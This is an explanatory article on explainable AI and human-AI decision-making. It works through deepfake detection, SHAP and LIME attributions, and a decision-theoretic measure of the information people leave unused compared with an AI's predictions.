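# Can explaining an AI's decision rule get people to use the evidence the AI uses?

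## What is the gap between what an AI uses and what people use?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system makes a prediction about a case and a person makes the final decision. Designers have proposed this arrangement for medicine, finance and other fields, hoping that the pair will decide better than either would alone. The AI and the person often use different evidence from the same case, and the AI's prediction alone does not show which evidence it used. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for showing people this evidence.

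Deepfake detection, the task of recognising videos manipulated with a neural network, is one example. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues (2022), people watched a video, reported how likely it was to be fake, and could then revise their answer after seeing a computer-vision model's prediction. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reanalysed those answers in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*. Of the seven visual features they examined, a flickering face carried the most information that people left unused when working without the model, and it was also the feature that the model's predictions reflected best. Seeing the prediction narrowed this gap but did not close it, so the researchers suggested explaining the AI's decision rule for the features people had missed.

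A *signal* is a piece of evidence available in a case, such as the flickering face. Machine-learning researchers call it a feature, and psychologists call it a cue. A *decision rule* is the way a person or an AI turns signals into a prediction or choice. A *prediction* is the rule's output for one case, such as a price or an 80% chance that a video is fake. An *explanation* is anything that accompanies the AI's prediction to convey how the AI reached it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, formally define it as a function of only the AI's input signals and its prediction.

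### Why people leave a signal unused

Someone who judges a flickering video to be genuine may not have noticed the flicker, or may have noticed it but given it too little weight by blaming a bad connection. In other cases, people cannot read the signal however hard they look. Their final answers alone don't show which cause was responsible.

Eye tracking can partly distinguish failing to notice evidence from misjudging it. Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, in about 30% of errors the radiologist's gaze never settled on the nodule. In another 25% it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to pick the nodule out from its background. In the remaining 45%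 the gaze stayed longer, and they inferred that the radiologist had recognised the nodule but misjudged it, so these seem to be errors in weighing the evidence. The split is rough because different abnormalities take different times to recognise, and a single time limit may misclassify them, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out. Still, it suggests that showing radiologists the areas they skipped would solve only part of the problem, a limit that *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* also notes.

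If the person has not noticed the signal, a highlight over the right part of the image may be enough. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, catalogued the visible flaws in computer-generated faces. In images from one generator, StyleGAN3, they found tiny oval or diamond-shaped skin textures that are easy to see under magnification but hard to see at normal size. They trained people to look for such flaws, and detection improved in most conditions of an experiment with 524 participants. Researchers prepared this training, and it did not explain an AI's rule. Such training does not always work. They cite an earlier study by Bray and colleagues in which telling people about visible flaws barely helped.

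A highlight helps much less when a person already sees the signal but misjudges its importance. They need to learn how much the signal should count and in which direction, and the right weight may vary with the source of the case. In the same catalogue, for example, overly smooth skin appeared in more than half of the sampled faces from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in none of those from StyleGAN3.

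Signals that people cannot interpret are the hardest to pass on. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately created two such signals in a house-price experiment by renaming the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish "Feature X" and "Feature Y", and rescaling their values. One screen showed that a value of 100 for Feature Y had lowered the AI's price by $6,200. Participants could use that information to lower their own estimates, but had no way to check whether it made sense.

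Medical images can contain signals that people can't read and nobody designed. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task that radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers could not trace this ability to any one region, and in most cases the models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, so highlighting a region would not usefully show people where the signal is.

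Researchers can sometimes teach people to read such a signal. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used an AI to find features of the retina that differ between the sexes, then taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. The doctors performed at chance before the training and significantly better after it. It is unclear how far this success extends, because *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind such predictions as elusive even with heat maps.

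An explanation can thus help people who haven't noticed a signal. It can also help people who give a signal the wrong weight, if it shows the size and direction of the signal's effect. If people can't read the signal, the explanation has to come with teaching or with a translation into something they can perceive. Guo, Ustun and Hullman make a related theoretical point that someone with no idea how signals relate to outcomes has no basis for judging either a prediction or its explanation.

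### Differences in data and knowledge

Unlike in the cases so far, the person and the AI often have different evidence, and the remedy is then different. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues (2024) separate differences in information from differences in capability. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) also treats unequal inputs as a separate source of complementary strengths.

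An AI may have data that the person lacks, such as a loan applicant's payment records that the loan officer never sees. The obvious remedy is to show the officer the records. An explanation may also help, because it can reveal some of the hidden data. For example, a large number beside "missed payments" gives the officer information about the applicant as well as about the rule. An experiment that mixes the two effects cannot show whether people learned to use evidence better or received more of it.

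The person may also know something the AI does not, as when a clinician notices something about a patient that is not in the record. An explanation of the AI's rule cannot supply this information, though it may show that the AI did not use it.

Chess is a nearly pure case of the gap in use, because the AI and the human both see the whole board. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats the queen to regroup on the queenside. A player who misses that move already has all the information needed to find it, so more data would not help.

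### Kinds of explanation

A small pricing model makes the main kinds easy to compare. It prices flats, in thousands, by the rule

price = 50 + 2 × area + 30 × balcony

where area is in square metres and balcony is 1 for a flat that has one and 0 for a flat that does not. A flat of 90 square metres with a balcony comes to 50 + 180 + 30 = 260.

The most direct way to explain an AI's decision rule is to state the rule or list its weights. This works when the rule uses two signals, but not when it is a neural network with millions of parameters. The best available explanation of such a network may be a simpler rule that imitates it.

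A *feature attribution* gives each signal a number for how far it moved the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

An explanation by example shows similar cases and leaves the person to work out what they share. For the flat, the examples might be three other flats that the model priced near 260. Schut and colleagues taught four top grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas this way, using sets of chess positions, and the grandmasters became better at finding its moves. The sample was very small, and grandmasters are unusually good at generalising from positions.

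A *counterfactual* describes a change to the case that would have changed the prediction. For example, the AI would price the same flat at 230 if it had no balcony.

Language models can also give written reasons for a prediction, such as "this flat is larger than most and has a balcony". Several recent deepfake detectors produce such text about suspicious images, and *XPlainVerse* (2026) is a large benchmark for explainable detection. Written reasons are easy for a lay reader to follow, but they may not match what the prediction depended on.

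### How SHAP and LIME work

The two most widely used methods for computing feature attributions are SHAP and LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction. Suppose the average flat is 80 square metres and half of all flats have a balcony. The average prediction is then 50 + 160 + 15 = 225, and the attributions have to account for the difference of 35 between 225 and 260.

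Adding the flat's area to what is known moves the expected price from 225 to 245. Adding the balcony moves it from 245 to 260. The attributions are therefore +20 for area and +15 for the balcony. For a rule like this one, which only multiplies signals by weights and adds them up, each attribution is the weight times the distance from the average, provided that the signals vary independently of each other:

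- area: 2 × (90 − 80) = +20
- balcony: 30 × (1 − 0.5) = +15

The order in which signals are added made no difference here, but it would if a balcony added more to the price of a large flat than to that of a small one. In that case, SHAP averages a signal's effect over every possible order. Shapley devised the averaging formula in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers sum exactly to the prediction, a missing signal gets zero, and a signal's number never falls when the model changes so that the signal contributes more.

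LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It generates many altered versions of the flat, gets the model's price for each, and fits a simple rule to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. If LIME works with the raw values, it recovers 2 per square metre and 30 for the balcony, because the pricing rule is itself a weighted sum.

The standard LIME software for tables of numbers instead cuts each continuous signal into ranges, four by default, and gives a number for the range a value falls in, such as "area between 85 and 100 square metres". Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that for a weighted-sum rule these numbers are proportional to the rule's weights, and that a signal the model doesn't use gets zero apart from sampling noise. They also found that LIME can produce misleading numbers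 for some other kinds of model, including those built from decision trees.

Both methods explain one prediction at a time, which is not the same as explaining the whole rule. The SHAP values for three flats show the difference:

| Flat | Predicted price | Area | Balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m², balcony | 260 | +20 | +15 |
| 80 m², balcony | 240 | 0 | +15 |
| 70 m², no balcony | 190 | −20 | −15 |

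The rule is the same in every row, and every square metre adds 2 to the price. But the explanation for the flat of 80 square metres assigns zero to area because that area is average, so someone who saw only this explanation might conclude that area does not matter. To price the next flat better, a person needs to see the rule stated or work it out from several cases. For complex models, Ribeiro and colleagues propose the compromise of explaining a small set of representative predictions.

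### From an explanation to a better decision

An explanation closes the gap only if it describes the AI's rule correctly, the person understands it, they then weigh the evidence differently, and their decisions improve as a result.

People can misread even a correct report of what an AI uses. In the pricing model, a flat's balcony has a SHAP value of +15, but removing the balcony would lower the predicted price by 30. The numbers differ because SHAP compares the flat with an average in which half the flats already have a balcony. An estate agent who took +15 as the value of a balcony would underestimate its effect by half. This misreading is natural, and it appears in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), which describes a SHAP value of +500 for a balcony as meaning that the balcony raises the predicted price by $500.

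An explanation could help with the third link in a way that a bare prediction cannot. Bauer and colleagues argue that an agent who sees only the AI's price can compare it with her own price, but can't compare her reasoning with the AI's. If she also sees how much area and balcony contribute to the AI's price, she can find where her reasoning differs and put more or less emphasis on either feature. She can also disagree and keep her own weights, or she can copy the AI's figure of 260, which changes her answer but not her use of the evidence.

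Whether new weights improve a person's decisions depends on whether the AI's rule is worth copying. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model, described by Caruana and colleagues (2015), that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, probably because those patients had been treated fastest. An accurate explanation would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor who adopted that weight would treat asthmatic patients less urgently than they need.

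## How can the gap be measured?

Designers can aim an explanation at a missed signal only if they know which signals people miss. One way to find out is to test which signals predict people's answers. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) had 89 people rate 40 short videos, tested whether their accuracy varied with the detection model's most diagnostic features, and searched separately for the facial features that predicted their judgments. Psychologists use the lens model to make a similar comparison between the weight people give each cue and the weight it deserves. These comparisons show which signals people respond to, but they do not directly show how much people's decisions could improve if they used a signal they now ignore.

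Guo and colleagues proposed a measure of that improvement in their 2024 analysis of the deepfake data and developed it further in the 2025 paper that contains the house-price experiment. The idea comes from *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which used a hypothetical ideal reasoner to calculate the most a chart could help the people in an experiment.

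### The decision problem and the payoff

The method starts from a decision problem, which has an unknown fact, a set of possible decisions, and a payoff for each combination of fact and decision. Guo and colleagues use the example of taking an umbrella. The payoff is −100 for getting caught in the rain without one, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. With these payoffs, taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. A forecast that raises the chance from 50% to 90% has no value, because the decision stays the same. The value of a signal therefore depends on the payoffs as well as on how well the signal predicts the weather.

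In the deepfake task, the decision is a stated belief between 0 and 1 that a video is fake. The truth is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine video, and the payoff is

payoff = 1 − (truth − belief)²

Someone who reports an 80% chance that a video is fake scores 0.96 if it is fake and 0.36 if it is genuine. Guo and colleagues chose this scoring rule because people maximise their average score by reporting what they believe. A score based on the plain distance between the reported probability and the truth would reward exaggeration. If a video had an 86% chance of being fake, reporting 86% would score about 0.76 on average, while reporting 100% would score 0.86.

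### The rational benchmark

The ideal reasoner knows how often every combination of signal and truth occurs. For each case it sees the signal V, works out the probability of each possible truth by Bayes' rule, and makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. The rational benchmark R(V) is its average payoff:

R(V) = average over the values v of V of [ max over decisions d of the expected payoff of d, given v ]

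Suppose half of all videos are fake. With no signal (∅), the reasoner does best by saying 50% every time. It is then off by 0.5 on every video and scores 0.75, so R(∅) = 0.750.

Suppose a flickering face appears in 60% of fakes and 10% of genuine videos. Out of 100 videos, 35 flicker, and 30 of those are fake, so the reasoner says 86% when it sees a flicker. Of the 65 videos without a flicker, 20 are fake, so it says 31%. It earns an average of 0.878 on the flickering videos and 0.787 on the others. Weighting these averages by group size gives R(flicker) = 0.819. Seeing whether a video flickers therefore adds 0.819 − 0.750 = 0.069 to the reasoner's average.

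### What someone's decisions already reveal

People may already use part of that 0.069. To find out how much, Guo and colleagues treat a person's decisions, D, as one more signal and show them to the ideal reasoner. Their premise is that any information people use will show up as variation in their decisions. If someone makes use of flicker, their answers for flickering videos will tend to differ from their answers for the rest, and the reasoner can exploit the difference. R(D) is what the reasoner earns from the decisions alone, and R(D ∪ V) is what it earns from the decisions and the signal together. The complementary information value of the signal is the difference:

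R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

The same formula works for an AI if D stands for its predictions. The table applies it to three imaginary decision-makers. The decision-maker in the middle row notices a random half of the flickers and calls those videos fake and all others genuine.

| Decision-maker | R(D) | R(D ∪ flicker) | Complementary information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person whose guesses carry no information | 0.750 | 0.819 | 0.069 |
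| Person who catches half of the flickers | 0.777 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| AI whose prediction separates the videos by flicker | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0 |

A low value can mean that the decisions already contain the signal's information, or that the signal was worth little. R(∅) and R(V) help to tell these apart. Flicker is worth 0.069 to someone with no other information, so the zero in the last row means that the AI's predictions already contain that information.

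R(D) is the score an ideal reasoner could earn from the person's answers, which can be higher than the person's own score. Suppose someone notices every flicker but gives it too little weight, answering 55% for flickering videos and 45% for the rest. This person earns about 0.77. The ideal reasoner can tell from each answer whether the video flickered, and replaces 55% with 86% and 45% with 31%, so R(D) is 0.819 and the complementary information value is zero. In this example, the complementary information value does not reflect a large mistake in weighing the evidence. The framework of Wu and colleagues detects the mistake by also comparing the person's own score with R(D), which separates failing to take in information from failing to act on it well. With several signals, some of the mistake would also appear in the complementary information value, because the other signals would obscure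 flicker's small effect on the answers.

The premise is also less reliable when decisions are coarse. Someone who studies the forecast carefully and takes an umbrella at both 40% and 90% has used the forecast, but an observer can't tell from the umbrella which forecast they saw. This problem is much smaller in the deepfake experiment because its slider moves in steps of one percentage point.

### Signals that matter only together

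Testing signals one at a time can miss signals that are useful only in combination. Suppose that two marks each appear in half of all videos, independently of each other, and that a video is fake exactly when one mark is present without the other. Knowing whether one mark is present leaves the chance of a fake at 50%, so a researcher who tested each mark separately would discard both. Knowing about both marks reveals whether the video is fake and raises the payoff from 0.75 to 1.

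Guo and colleagues deal with this by using the Shapley value, the averaging formula behind SHAP. A mark contributes 0 when it is added first and 0.25 when it is added second, so each gets 0.125. Here the formula divides up an improvement in payoff, which depends on the truth, and not a prediction. (ILIV-SHAP, a later explanation method by the same group, combines the two.)

Signals that duplicate each other cause the opposite problem. If a second flaw always accompanied flicker, each would be worth 0.069 alone, but the pair would also be worth only 0.069. The Shapley value would give each about 0.034, so a strong signal could look weak because another signal duplicates it. The averaging also covers only recorded signals, a limit that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

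### The deepfake analysis

The data come from the experiment that Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) first reported in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*. The experiment mainly used 50 ten-second videos of unknown actors, half of them fake. Most of the 9,492 participants found the website on their own, and 304 came through the recruitment service Prolific. (Guo and colleagues give the number as 5,524, but that is the number of participants in a separate experiment, which used pairs of videos and no AI predictions.) The researchers labelled each video by hand for seven features: graininess, blurriness, darkness, a flickering face, two people, a floating distraction, and a person with dark skin.

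Guo and colleagues quote an accuracy of 65% for the AI, which is what it scored on 4,000 previously unseen videos when it won a public competition. That figure understates its accuracy on the videos that participants saw. It was right on 80% of those 50 videos, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 78% for a set of 54 that includes four videos of political leaders.

Guo and colleagues placed everyone's decisions on a scale from no information (a payoff of 0.75) to full information (all seven labels, the AI's predictions, and people's answers before and after seeing those predictions). The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, a figure unrelated to the AI's accuracy in the competition. People's answers contained about 15% before they saw the AI's prediction and about 30% afterward, whereas copying the AI would have given them 65%.

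The 15% describes single answers, which are noisy, so it doesn't measure what people can see. Individuals were right 66% to 69% of the time. When Groh and colleagues averaged the answers for each video, the recruited participants' average was right on 76% of videos and the website visitors' average on 80%, as good as the AI. Averaging could not have helped this much if everyone had missed the same signals, so a good part of the shortfall probably comes from people using what they see inconsistently.

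The same is likely true of flicker. People left it more unused than any other signal, but they did use it. Recruited participants were 24 percentage points more accurate on fakes when the face flickered, and the AI was 17 points more accurate. The participants seem to have resembled the imaginary person who catches half of the flickers, and who gains from the signal but leaves more than half of its value unused. The instructions may have contributed by warning people that some videos contained distractions, such as flickering shapes and moving faces, that did not necessarily mean the video was a deepfake.

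The result for skin colour was the opposite. Of the seven signals, the AI's predictions reflected the presence of a person with dark skin least, while people's decisions reflected it second most. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the AI relied less on sensitive information than people did. The 2025 paper more cautiously describes the label as a subjective visual attribute that does not support causal or demographic conclusions.

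Showing people the AI's prediction slightly narrowed the gap for flicker but hardly changed how much value people left unused in the other signals. Guo and colleagues took this as evidence that people relied on the prediction without processing the information in it. A simpler explanation may be that people mostly kept their first answer, which would also leave those signals unused. Participants changed their answer in only 24% of trials.

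These results cover one AI, built for a competition that ended in 2020, and one set of videos. *Is this real?*, a newer comparison of people and machines, found that on videos people were more accurate than the detection algorithm it tested, while on still images people did no better than chance and a different algorithm was very accurate. Another AI could easily have different strengths, so researchers have to measure what people miss separately for each system and task.

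### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to chest X-rays. They fine-tuned five image models to predict heart problems, treated the results of two blood tests as the truth, and used radiologists' written reports as the human decisions. Each model added at least 20% of the total available information value to what the reports contained, and the reports also added information to every model. The VisionTransformer model added the most under every payoff they tried, which is useful because doctors may judge a missed diagnosis more harshly for some patients than for others.

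A software tool had reduced each report to a set of findings marked positive, negative or uncertain, and that step probably lost some of what the radiologist noticed. The radiologists were also describing images during ordinary care, and nobody had asked them to predict a blood test. For both reasons, we can't conclude that they missed a fifth of the information.

### Carrying information is not the same as using a signal

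If flicker has almost no complementary information value over an AI's predictions, the predictions already contain the information in flicker, but the AI may not use flicker to make them. Suppose one fault in the deepfake software causes both a flicker and a smudge along the jaw, and the AI responds only to the smudge. Its predictions will separate flickering videos from steady ones perfectly, so flicker will have zero complementary information value over them. An explanation that the AI based its prediction on flicker would still be false.

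Something like this may well have happened with the real detector. According to Groh and colleagues, it worked by locating faces in a sample of still frames from each video. Flicker is a change between frames, so a model that processes frames separately cannot detect it. The AI more likely picked up flaws within single frames that tend to occur in the same videos as flicker. The decision rule that Guo and colleagues suggested explaining may therefore not include flicker.

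Teaching people to look for flicker could still help, because flicker predicts fakes in these videos. They would be learning a fact about the videos that the AI's predictions had helped reveal. But if newer software produced smudges without flicker, the AI would still detect the fakes, while people trained to look for flicker would miss them.

Researchers can test whether an AI uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the prediction changes. Groh and colleagues did this with features of the videos other than flicker. Covering the actors' eyes with a black bar lowered recruited participants' accuracy by about 4 percentage points and made no measurable difference to the AI's. Turning the videos upside down lowered the AI's accuracy by 12 points. Neither research team reports doing a similar test for flicker, which would involve smoothing it out of the videos and running the AI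 again.

High values also need careful interpretation, because a signal can add value to an AI's predictions just by showing when the AI is unreliable. The AI was about 22 points worse at recognising genuine videos when two people appeared in them. An ideal reasoner who knows this will trust a verdict of "fake" less when it sees two people. This will raise its payoff even if the number of people has nothing to do with whether a video is fake. The skin-colour result may have a similar cause. The AI was about 12 points less accurate on videos showing someone with dark skin, although a difference of that size could be chance in so few videos. People were also about 9 points less accurate on these videos, so even if they did use skin colour more than the AI did, there is little sign that it helped them.

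### Small samples and hand labels

The experiment collected tens of thousands of answers but used only about 50 videos, and the number of videos limits how precisely we can estimate a signal's relation to the truth. Dark skin appeared in 12 of the 50. Suppose skin colour has no bearing on whether a video is fake, but 8 of those 12 happen to be fakes. The formula would then give skin colour a value of about 0.009. A random draw of 12 videos from 25 fakes and 25 genuine ones would be at least this uneven about one time in three. An effect as large as the 0.069 in the flicker example would stand out from such noise, but the order of the weaker signals might change with a new set of videos.

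A related problem is that the AI's predictions can look more informative than they are, because a particular percentage may identify a single video. In Groh and colleagues' results, for example, only one video has a prediction of 62%, and it is a fake. A reasoner who learned only from these videos would treat "62%" as proof of a fake. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show that learning from and scoring on the same data gives an upper bound on the benchmark. They obtain a lower bound by grouping similar signals and checking the result on data they had set aside.

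For images and text, where the same signal rarely occurs twice, Guo and colleagues train two predictors, one on the decisions alone and one on the decisions plus the signal. They use each predictor in place of the ideal reasoner and take the difference in average payoffs as the estimate. The estimate depends on the type of predictor. For the information value of the chest X-rays, it was 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

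Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the estimate can fall short. The limit depends on how far the predictor's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. For the neural network it is 0.072, almost as large as the estimate itself. They compared predictors only on the X-rays, so it is hard to say how stable the deepfake percentages are.

Hand labels also limit what the method can find. A label of "flicker" or "no flicker" doesn't record how strong the flicker was or when it occurred, and the method cannot find a signal that nobody thought to label. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human labeller with a language model, which reads texts such as radiology reports and lists the findings in them. The paper then trains the model to pick out the findings that add most to an existing recommendation, and drops rare findings to reduce noise. This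 widens the search considerably, but the language model can mislabel a text, as a person can mislabel a video.

### A benchmark that people may not reach

The ideal reasoner knows exactly how often each signal goes with a fake and how often a given answer from a person or an AI is right, which no participant knows. Wu and colleagues use this benchmark as an upper limit and do not assume that people reason this way. A large complementary information value means only that there is room for improvement.

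People can fall far short of that limit. Guo and colleagues examined an existing dataset in which 1,088 people answered yes-or-no questions before and after seeing an AI's confidence. For four tasks, they compared the complementary information value of the AI's confidence with how much people's squared error fell.

| Task | Complementary information value of the AI's confidence | Actual fall in people's squared error |
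|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

People improved by between about an eighth and just over a third of the complementary information value. Guo and colleagues conclude that this value predicts how much people improve. Four tasks are weak evidence for that, and people gained more on the cities task than on the census task even though the AI had less to add on the cities task.

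Recent theory suggests why people gain less from an AI's information than they could. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an ideal decision-maker never does worse with the AI's information than without it, and gains less the more that information overlaps with their own. People who combine the two imperfectly may do worse. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, note that people routinely fail to realise the gains even when a model's signal is useful, and study the difficulty of not knowing how good one's own information is compared with the AI's. An explanation computed from the AI's inputs and prediction gives nothing new to an ideal reasoner who already has both, so it can improve the decisions of people who have both only by helping them use that information better.

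## What can an explanation add to a prediction in principle?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that this holds for every explanation that depends only on the case and the prediction, including SHAP values, LIME, counterfactuals and similar past cases. Whether an explanation can teach people the AI's decision rule, or only help them with the current case, depends on what people lack compared with the ideal reasoner.

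### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The proof uses an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. One source of information is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce the first from the second without learning anything more about the truth. For example, a blurred photocopy is a garbling of the original page, because anyone who has the page could make one. Blackwell proved that, for any decision, no one can do better with a garbling than with the original.

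An explanation is a garbling of the case and the prediction taken together. The flat of 90 square metres with a balcony, priced at 260, has SHAP values of +20 and +15. The only things about this flat that enter the calculation are its signals and its predicted price. Write X for the signals, P for the prediction and E for the explanation. Once X and P are fixed, E is the same whatever the truth turns out to be, so reading it does not change the odds:

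Pr(truth | X, P, E) = Pr(truth | X, P)

The reasoner therefore makes the same decision as before and earns the same payoff. In terms of the rational benchmark,

R(X ∪ P ∪ E) = R(X ∪ P)

LIME's random sampling makes no difference, because the noise is unrelated to the truth. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for a reasoner who sees every signal the AI used, because P is then a garbling of X, so R(X ∪ P) = R(X).

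This reasoner already knows exactly how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome, so it has no use for an AI. But a person can reason flawlessly and still not know how often a flickering video is fake, so the proof does not support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that anyone who offers people an explanation is assuming that they are irrational. The AI has learned something about how often such videos are fake from its training videos, and an explanation of its rule may convey some of it. The explanation could then teach a person something about videos in general, even though the theorem rules out its adding new evidence about the video on the screen.

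Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, had reached a similar result by distinguishing between understanding the AI and understanding the task. They showed that once people can see the prediction, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the task, or their ability to tell when the model is wrong, unless they already know something about the task. They imagine an alien who sorts texts by topic but knows no human language. Highlighting the word "basketball" shows the alien that the model links that string of characters with sport. The alien can't tell whether the link makes sense, so it can do no better than accept the model's label.

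That theorem also concerns the text in front of the alien. If the alien knew the model was usually right, it could collect such links from many texts and then sort new texts without the model. Chen and colleagues allow for this possibility, which they call expanding human intuitions, and it is the one that matters for passing on a rule.

### What people lack

In the flicker example from the previous section, the ideal reasoner earned 0.819 by noticing every flicker and knowing what each one meant. People can earn less than that for several reasons.

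One is limited attention. The imaginary person who catches half of the flickers has a garbled version of the video. An explanation that pointed out every flicker would add the missing 0.042 to their payoff. If the explanation were then removed, the payoff would drop back unless the person had learned to watch faces more closely. Explanations also take up attention. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed participants looking more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Their rate of accepting the AI's advice did not change significantly.

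People can't see some signals however carefully they look, such as the patterns in X-rays that a machine can detect but radiologists cannot. Translating such a signal into a label or a number may improve every decision where the person has that label or number, but they will need the machine again for the next X-ray.

People may also know the odds and still choose badly, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Guo and colleagues suggest that such people could compare the AI's reasons with their own to judge how likely the AI is to be right, and follow it accordingly. Their decisions could then improve even though they weigh every signal as before.

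Finally, people may not know how signals relate to outcomes. Someone who sees every flicker but doesn't know what it means can only answer 50% each time, for a payoff of 0.750. Learning how often videos with and without a flicker are fake raises the payoff to 0.819, and it stays there when the AI is switched off. This limit matters most for passing on a learned rule, because the person lacks that rule.

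To learn from the AI's rule, people need some reason to believe that it tracks the truth. They might have seen the AI's track record, received feedback on their own answers, or known enough to check parts of the rule. Without any of these, they tend to defer to the AI. Chen and colleagues asked 242 people whether someone earned more than $50,000, given the person's age and education. Participants saw a prediction, with a highlight on whichever of the two features had supposedly mattered more. The researchers invented the predictions, and half of them went against the common view that education matters most and raises income. People agreed with 54% of the predictions when the features were named, and with 71% when they were labeled "feature A" and "feature B".

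The highlight had a modest effect. Among people who held the common view, 91% agreed with a prediction that fitted that view when the highlight was on education, and 84% agreed when the highlight was odd, such as young age as the reason for a high income. People seem to have judged mainly the prediction and, to a lesser extent, the reason for it.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that separate what an explanation could achieve from what it does achieve. D stands for the decisions people make when they have the case and the prediction but no explanation.

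| Quantity | Definition | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | Cases with known outcomes |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(D) | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | Average payoff with the explanation minus average payoff without it | A randomised experiment |

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain by telling one case from another. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. If 99% of videos were fake, always answering "fake" would be right 99% of the time, and no explanation could help much. The human-complementary value is the complementary information value of the whole case. If people know things that X does not record, its first term becomes R(X ∪ D).

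Splitting both quantities isolates what the explanation conveys by itself. R(E) − R(∅) is what the ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation without seeing the case, and R(D ∪ E) − R(D) is what the explanation would add to people's decisions. The rest of the potential gain has to come from the case. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the decision whether to perform a biopsy based on a chest X-ray. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best fixed decision's score. Similar past cases conveyed more by themselves than LIME or SHAP did, but every kind of explanation conveyed much less than the X-ray.

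Researchers estimate the three quantities in the order of the table, from least to most effort, and can stop early if there is little to gain. They then compare the experiment's result with the two ceilings. An improvement of 0.02 is disappointing if people could have gained 0.30, but close to the best possible if they could have gained 0.03. The behavioural value may be negative. It may also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation did worse than they would have by always giving the same answer. Guo and colleagues regard the latter as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the base rate might have helped just as much.

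The ceilings are less firm for text and images, because Guo and colleagues group similar cases to stop the reasoner from memorising the data. The reasoner sees only which group a case is in, so a person who reads the full text could in principle beat it. People read full reviews in the experiments below, so the ceilings there are estimates rather than strict limits.

### Deceptive reviews and random highlights

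Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants read reviews of Chicago hotels and decided whether each was genuine or written by someone paid to invent a stay. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word was right on 87% of the reviews. Each group had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews.

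In the reanalysis, a heatmap shading the ten words with the largest weights raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13). Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and shading ten random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

The accuracies Lai and Tan report show that these gains are relative to the group who saw the review and the AI's prediction but no statement of the AI's accuracy. The figure below for the random heatmap is that group's accuracy plus the reanalysed gain.

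| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and random heatmap | about 69% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to people being poor at judging deception without an explanation. But the comparison group already had the AI's predictions, which were right 87% of the time, and could have raised their accuracy by 25 points just by trusting the AI enough to copy them.

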